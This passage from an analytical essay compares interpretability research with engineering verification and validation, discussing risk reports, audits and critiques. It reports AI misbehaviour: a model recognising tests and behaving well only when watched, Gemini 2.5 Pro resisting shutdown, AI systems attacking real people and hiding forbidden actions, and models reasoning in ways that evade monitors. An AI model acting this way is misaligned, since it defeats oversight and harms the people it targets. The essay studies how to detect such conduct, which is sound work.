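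Interpretability therefore served as a check on the tests rather than an explanation of the model. The worry is that a test changes the behaviour it measures, as a strain gauge would if it stiffened the wing it was attached to. Taken at face value, the result means that ordinary tests understate the model's willingness to help with misuse because it recognises them, but distort the results on deception much less. Suppressing a direction can also change behaviour by disturbing the network, so this reading depends on a control, such as suppressing random directions of the same size.

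The first claim in the August report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz summarises the evidence as tests in which the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. A model that recognised those tests could hide its ability, and he writes that evidence from an interpretability method known as NLA offers "some reassurance" about this. Interpretability therefore gives modest support to a claim on which much of the argument depends. It hasn't settled the matter, since Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

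METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They consider the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they aren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk.

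This external review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. For level 3 in solution verification, the PCMM requires independent people to reproduce the important results, and METR's reviewers did not have the access to do that for this review.

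These documents don't show a company releasing a model because researchers had explained one of its circuits, so the evidence that interpretability did supply can be weaker than the table's last column requires. But if limited capability is the main reason to think that today's models are safe, the safety argument for a much more capable model will have to depend more on evidence about its alignment, and the interpretability part of that evidence will need higher scores.

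### Grading and auditing the claims

Outsiders also need claims precise enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies' statements about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators too. Cotra acknowledges limits to this, since METR's own investigation of a security incident at OpenAI described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

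Interpretability researchers have proposed more specific ways to check their claims. *Verdicts*, part of an online framework called Mechanistic Validity, grades claims on a five-tier scale.

| Tier | What the claim needs, in addition to the tiers below |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting a random one of the same size |
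| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour and affects it more than unrelated ones, and the result is repeatable |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears in new prompts or in models of another size |
| Validated (within scope) | Every component has a known function, and a new numerical prediction has come true |

Two other verdicts are for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that the evidence can't distinguish from a rival explanation. The second would have applied to claims about how the permutation networks work before Wu, Jaburi and colleagues connected the two competing accounts.

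*Verdicts* places the indirect-object circuit, as originally tested, on the second tier. It also reports that the circuit keeps less than half of the network's performance when values from other prompts replace the averages. This assessment agrees fairly well with the PCMM scores above, in which validation scores highest.

The two schemes also treat weak evidence in a similar way. In *Verdicts*, the weakest of five kinds of evidence sets the tier, so strong evidence of one kind can't make up for poor measurement. A full verdict lists the strongest and weakest evidence, the experiment needed next and the scope of the claim, which is more useful than a tier alone. But none of the tiers requires researchers to test their software on a problem with a known answer, so a claim could in principle reach the top tier without code verification.

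Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, instead of leaving them scattered across forums and chat servers. The community would turn the practices that prove useful into guidelines, such as intervening on the network after finding a property with a probe. Auditors would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if someone found a bug in an experiment, readers could trace every later claim that relied on it. Lan and colleagues present this as a proposal to debate and warn that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigour.

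In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) have already automated part of such an audit with MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read a paper's claims, run its code and fill in a checklist. The agents check whether the results support the claims, whether a fresh run reproduces the results, and whether the finding carries over to another model or to new data. The researchers tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were human-written repositories. AI agents had produced the other 20, of which ten were replications of published work and ten were answers to open-ended questions.

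More than 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. AI agents wrote most of the sample, so these aren't failure rates for published papers. The marking was also strict, because each evaluation ran three times and an item failed if any run failed it. Many of the failures were missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which can stop a program from running without making its conclusions wrong.

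Some problems were more serious. In one replication, a validation step checked only whether an item was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task. In another, the correlation was 0.66 in the original run and 0.72 in the fresh run, because the original had used only some of the examples, with no explanation given. An engineer would also want to know the uncertainty of each figure before deciding how much a difference of 0.06 matters.

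Bai and colleagues compared the agents with human judges who used the same checklists, and the two agreed more than 80% of the time. The agents caught 67 of the 87 failures the humans found and 51 that the humans missed. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agents couldn't see or run the code, which is good evidence that reading a paper is a poor substitute for running its experiments. But the three human judges also wrote the study, and only one of them assessed each piece of research, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed.

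Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately left reproducibility out of the general definition of their levels. They consider it important as proof that the evidence exists, but not as a measure of its quality. A reproducible circuit result can also be wrong, because a script that ablates the wrong heads will produce the same faithfulness score on every run. MechEvalAgent checks whether code correctly implements the computation the researchers describe, but an agent can miss a mistake when it reads a script, just as a person can. Running the script on a compiled network first would expose the bug, because the script would give the wrong answer.

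## Where the comparison fails

A trained network differs from a wing or a reactor in several ways that affect how well interpretability researchers can test an explanation of it. One difference helps them greatly, but the others mostly make their work harder. Some critics go further and argue that researchers should stop seeking mechanistic explanations of networks, or should at least judge their methods by some other standard.

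### Exact measurements

An engineer who measures a wing's deflection twice gets two slightly different numbers, and strain gauges cover only a few points on the wing. A researcher who has a network's weights can record every internal value on any input, with no error except rounding. The researcher can also change one value and hold the others fixed, which no engineer can do to a wing in flight. For a single prompt, the measurement error in V&V 20's formula is therefore practically zero, and the remaining data uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

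Full access to a model's internals makes interpretability easier than engineering, within limits. Outsiders have this access only when the model's weights are public. An intervention can also push a network into a state that no real input would produce, and even a perfect measurement of that state may reveal little about how the network normally works.

### An exact description but no theory

The beam equation follows from the balance of forces and the measured properties of the metal. In one respect, interpretability researchers start with more, because a network's weights specify everything it computes. But a list of weights is more like a list of the wing's atoms than the beam equation. Beam theory ignores the atoms, and engineers can say when it will work. For example, the beam must be long compared with its thickness and must not bend too far.

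Nobody can derive "the network finds the repeated name and discards it" from GPT-2's weights in this way, or say from theory when that description will stop being true. Researchers infer their explanations from experiments, so an explanation has little support outside the conditions of those experiments. For most of their approximations, they also have no theory of how fast the error should shrink. This lack of theory is probably the most serious difference, because it weakens every argument for relying on an explanation in new conditions.

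### No agreed quantity of interest

An engineer who needs to predict the tip deflection to within 5 cm knows what to measure and when to stop improving the model. Interpretability researchers often want to understand a network but have no agreed measure of understanding.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder of a given sparsity reconstructed a network's internal values. Some designs improved the scores, but the team couldn't tell what the improvement meant. "What error do we need?" they ask. An engineer would set the acceptable error according to the decision the simulation will inform, but the team had no particular decision in mind and so had no clear way to judge whether an error was small enough.

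Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by choosing a quantity in advance, such as the share of the network's mistakes that an explanation predicts. That wouldn't capture everything people mean by understanding, but it would let them test whether an explanation is wrong.

### Models that go out of date

Engineers have time for a slow programme of tests because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer had used the older models to validate a monitor that reads written reasoning,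 it would need more evidence to rely on that monitor for the newer ones.

Nanda and colleagues think that when researchers study a model very unlike future systems, most of what they learn about the model itself isn't directly useful, and the main benefit is learning which methods work. They therefore hold projects on GPT-2 small to a higher standard, since a finding there could easily be a quirk of that network.

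Evidence about methods lasts longer than evidence about a particular model. If a patching script has passed a test on a compiled network, much of that evidence still applies when the script runs on next year's model, provided the new model has a similar architecture. But researchers have to collect new evidence that an explanation fits the new model. Replacing models quickly thus makes validation harder and code verification more worthwhile. Once a researcher has automated a test, it is easy to repeat on each new model.

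### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a wing doesn't bend less because it is on a test rig. Nanda and colleagues write that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team then subtracted a *steering vector*, here a direction in the model's internal activations associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%.

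The engineering scheme doesn't prepare researchers for a model that can tell it is being tested. However realistic they make the prompts, the test conditions differ from the conditions of use if the model still recognizes the test. Their exact access to the model partly solves this problem. Anthropic's researchers could weaken the model's recognition directly, whereas doctors running a drug trial can't remove a patient's awareness of being treated and so give some patients a placebo. But after weakening the recognition, the researchers were observing an altered model.

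The problem is much smaller for most circuits researchers have studied. There is no reason to think that GPT-2 small handles a sentence about Mary and John differently because the sentence is part of an experiment.

### The argument that nobody can validate a model

Some scientists object to the word "validation" even for physical simulations. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify or validate models of groundwater and rock chemistry like those people were using to claim that proposed nuclear waste sites would be safe.

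"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" argues that a statement can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a *closed system*, where nothing outside the system can affect the outcome. Its example is the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains and the writer goes out because of a death in the family, the statement was sincere but incomplete, since it left out everything that might interfere. Models of the earth are incomplete in the same way, because they rely on partly known inputs and simplifying assumptions.

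If a model disagrees with the measurements, the fault could lie in its main hypothesis or in any of its other assumptions. If it agrees, a different model might agree too, or two errors might have cancelled. Concluding from the agreement that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, if a writer stays home to revise a paper when it rains, finding the writer at home revising doesn't prove that it is raining.

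Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer to say that observations *confirm* a model to some degree, and more strongly when they are numerous and varied. They especially criticize hydrologists who fit a model to half of their data and "verify" it against the other half. The model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust it again. In effect, the model has failed its test, and the test data have become more calibration data.

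### The engineers' reply

Rykiel (1996) found that some authors in ecology considered validation essential, while others, including Oreskes and her co-authors, considered it impossible. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Engineers use "validation" to mean a measurement of accuracy, as in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, a paper from Sandia. Oberkampf (2014) gave earth scientists much the same definition in *Concepts and Practice of Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification*.

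An engineer who reports that the wing model's prediction was off by 3.2 cm commits no fallacy, because she hasn't claimed that the model is true. Oreskes and her co-authors accept such statements, since they say that modellers can speak of the accuracy of a fit.

The reply works for measured accuracy but not for predictions in new conditions, as engineers largely concede. Babuška and Oden argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006) that engineers can verify a computation with high confidence but that validation remains the main obstacle.

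The objection to the word "validated" also has some merit. Oreskes and colleagues think it encourages modellers to claim success, and they quote a US Department of Energy definition under which a validated model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", so at least one official body did make the claim they were attacking. In an interpretability paper, "we validated the circuit" invites the same misunderstanding, which a specific result such as "the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference under this ablation" avoids.

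### Is a network a closed system?

Oreskes and her co-authors expected their argument to apply to many artificial intelligence models. But they were writing about models that represent something in the world, and an interpretability explanation represents a network. The table compares their reasons for calling earth models open with what holds for a trained network running on a fixed set of inputs.

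| Source of openness | Groundwater model | Network on fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown inputs | Modellers have measured the rock in only a few places | Researchers can read every weight and every input |
| Lost detail | The equations average the flow over many pores | The network has no hidden finer scale, though an explanation may leave things out |
| Assumptions in the measurements | Chemical analysis relies on corrections and assumed equilibrium | The software records internal values directly |
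| Changing conditions | The site may change in unexpected ways | Neither the weights nor the inputs change |

The network is closed by these criteria, so researchers can prove statements about it in the strong sense that Oreskes and her co-authors reserve for logic and mathematics. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did this for permutation networks.

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a model, because natural systems are never closed and because more than one model can produce the same results. The second reason also applies to closed systems, such as Hadad and colleagues' toy network, where several circuits fitted every input.

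They also remark that complete access to nature "would obviate the need for modeling", but this seems not to hold for neural networks. Researchers have complete access to an open model and still need an explanation of it, because nobody can understand billions of weights by reading them.

In practice, the system also tends not to stay closed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, too many for anyone to test, and a deployed model may read web pages that didn't exist when researchers tested it.

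The wording of an explanation can also make the system open. Researchers can verify a claim about a network's arithmetic on fixed inputs, for example by proving that a feature's activation exceeds 3 on every input in some set. They can't prove in the same way that the feature detects deception, because people have to decide what counts as deception. They can only confirm claims like this one about what the arithmetic means.

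### Stuck at level zero

Verification and validation also take a lot of work, and engineers have struggled to adopt them even at Sandia, where the Predictive Capability Maturity Model began. *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*, a short 2013 position paper by Kelly, Rider and colleagues, discusses programs that simulate computer hardware, which designers were using to plan a new generation of supercomputers. It argues that, with few exceptions, these simulators "cannot defend their predictive capabilities".

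The paper is an appeal to colleagues and contains no survey, so it doesn't show how many projects were at level zero. It doesn't cover simulation codes for missiles or reactors either, but computer hardware is a closer match to neural networks than a missile is. Engineers can time an existing computer precisely and repeat the test as often as they like, yet according to Kelly and her co-authors, most simulator developers still hadn't done enough validation. Evidently, even when measurements are easy to make, developers may not compare their simulators' predictions with them.

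Kelly and colleagues attribute some of this to specialisation. A team might calibrate its model of a communication subsystem very carefully but ignore other sources of data or the uncertainty of the result. They also ask whether modellers could agree on "how not to cheat in calibration", which suggests that modellers hadn't yet agreed.

The full validation scheme would take at least as much work in interpretability as in engineering. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers needed months of intensive work to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The model could have become outdated before researchers finished testing that finding at every level of a validation hierarchy.

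Requiring this of every paper would therefore be a mistake, because it would take time that researchers could spend on better methods. A known-answer test for the software and a comparison with random components take much less work, and either can expose a serious error. Researchers can leave the more laborious tests until someone intends to rely on the explanation.

### Complex networks may have no compact explanation

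For Hendrycks and Hiscott, the deeper problem is that there may be no suitable explanation to test. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which have enormous numbers of parts with weak, nonlinear connections. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short description captured the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller model instead.

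They also argue that a short explanation is most likely to leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. One past disappointment they cite is a 2021 study of BERT, in which a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence but the pattern disappeared on another dataset. They describe the returns from interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend *representation engineering*, which they have used themselves. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor or change a model's behaviour, without first explaining the individual parts.

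A model's size is a strong argument against a short explanation of the whole model, but a weaker one against a short explanation of one behaviour. The beam equation is far simpler than the wing because it covers only bending. The argument about unusual cases is better, because engineers know roughly when the beam equation will fail, while researchers who found a circuit on ordinary sentences have no comparable knowledge of when it will stop explaining the model's behaviour.

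Cammarata disputes the idea that larger networks must be harder to read. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all of them were broadly legible. In the smaller versions, one neuron might respond to cars in general, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds of car. If language models are similar, researchers may be able to understand their parts. But a readable list of hundreds of thousands of parts isn't a compact explanation, so Cammarata could be right about neurons even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about whole models.

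Representation engineering needs evidence too. The claim that a certain direction represents honesty is also an explanation, and it may hold on one dataset and fail on the next, as many probes do.

### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's team no longer aims for a complete reverse-engineering of networks. Nanda and colleagues now recommend that each project try the simplest methods first and have a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward a goal that matters for future ones. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they did not need to examine the network's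 internals.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text could miss problems. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

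These decisions show where two experienced teams expect to be most useful. They aren't strong evidence that complete explanations are impossible, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out success with more time and investment.

### Can success on a task replace validation?

Doctors could see that aspirin helped, so they prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works. A probe that detects requests for cyberattacks can also be useful before anyone explains the network. If developers have tested it on the kind of prompts it will receive, they can rely on its measured error rates. Those rates may become inaccurate when attackers change their methods, but so may many explanations.

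Success can replace an explanation only if researchers can tell when they have succeeded. They can't yet tell in the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, which Nanda and colleagues use as their motivating example. Nobody knows how often the model would misbehave if it were sure it wasn't being tested, so the 8% can't be checked against a known rate. It may be too high if the steering vector also made the model less careful in general, or too low if the model still partly recognised the tests. To choose between these possibilities, researchers have to test the claim that the vector represents recognition of a test, which means validating an explanation. They could begin by training a model to misbehave at a known rate outside tests and checking whether the same procedure recovers that rate.

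Investigations of real incidents need explanations too. No benchmark contains the reason a model attacked a particular system, but investigators can replay the transcript with the suspected cause removed and see whether the attack still happens, which air-crash investigators can't do with a real crash.

Optimising for a proxy can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods need more resources than methods that look only at a model's outputs, but have to beat them on the same tasks. The research that survives is then whatever performs best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This concern is fair, because performance on a task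 doesn't show which method gives the more accurate account of the network. For example, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, but that comparison leaves their relative accuracy unknown.

The pragmatic approach includes more validation than its name suggests. When a project is meant to produce understanding, Nanda and colleagues allow the proxy task to be a falsifiable prediction based on the explanation. An engineer would call testing that prediction validation. Nanda and colleagues also praise a study in which Marks and colleagues ran a known-answer test of other researchers' methods by training a hidden goal into a model and having the researchers try to discover it without being told what it was.

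### Standards from medicine and measurement

Interpretability researchers can also borrow standards from fields that have few exact laws. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, part of the same online framework as *Verdicts*, cites neuroscience, pharmacology, epidemiology and measurement theory as fields that study mechanisms that nobody can observe directly. Like the Sandia scheme, the framework avoids a single overall score. The framework is most useful for questions that engineers seldom face.

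The comparison with engineering also fails on what a measurement means. Engineers rarely have to ask whether a ruler measures length, but interpretability researchers have to ask what their tests measure, as psychologists do when they use a questionnaire to measure anxiety. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of an MLP that scores 0.48 on a test related to verb agreement. The test swaps the MLP's values and checks whether the output changes as a proposed account of verb agreement predicts. The score alone doesn't show that the MLP carries out the step the account assigns to it. Researchers also need to know what random directions and an untrained network would score, whether the MLP matters equally for unrelated tasks, and whether the result holds for other random seeds. These comparisons serve some of the same purposes as a control group in medicine.

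Another mistake under the framework is *level inflation*, which means claiming to have found an algorithm after showing only that certain components matter. This can make a failed replication seem to contradict the claim about the algorithm. In Pythia, individual heads changed function during training while the algorithm stayed the same. Failing to find a particular head in a later checkpoint would be evidence against a claim about that head, but not against the claim about the algorithm.

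The advice on conflicting methods is the furthest from engineering practice. Mechanistic Validity reports a case in which an analysis of a network's weights and a version of attribution patching identified almost entirely different components as the circuit. The framework recommends publishing the disagreement as a main result instead of choosing one method's answer. One method may be faulty, or the two may be detecting different real properties of the network. The researchers may also not have defined "the circuit" precisely enough for there to be one right answer, a problem engineers don't have when they measure how far a wing bends.
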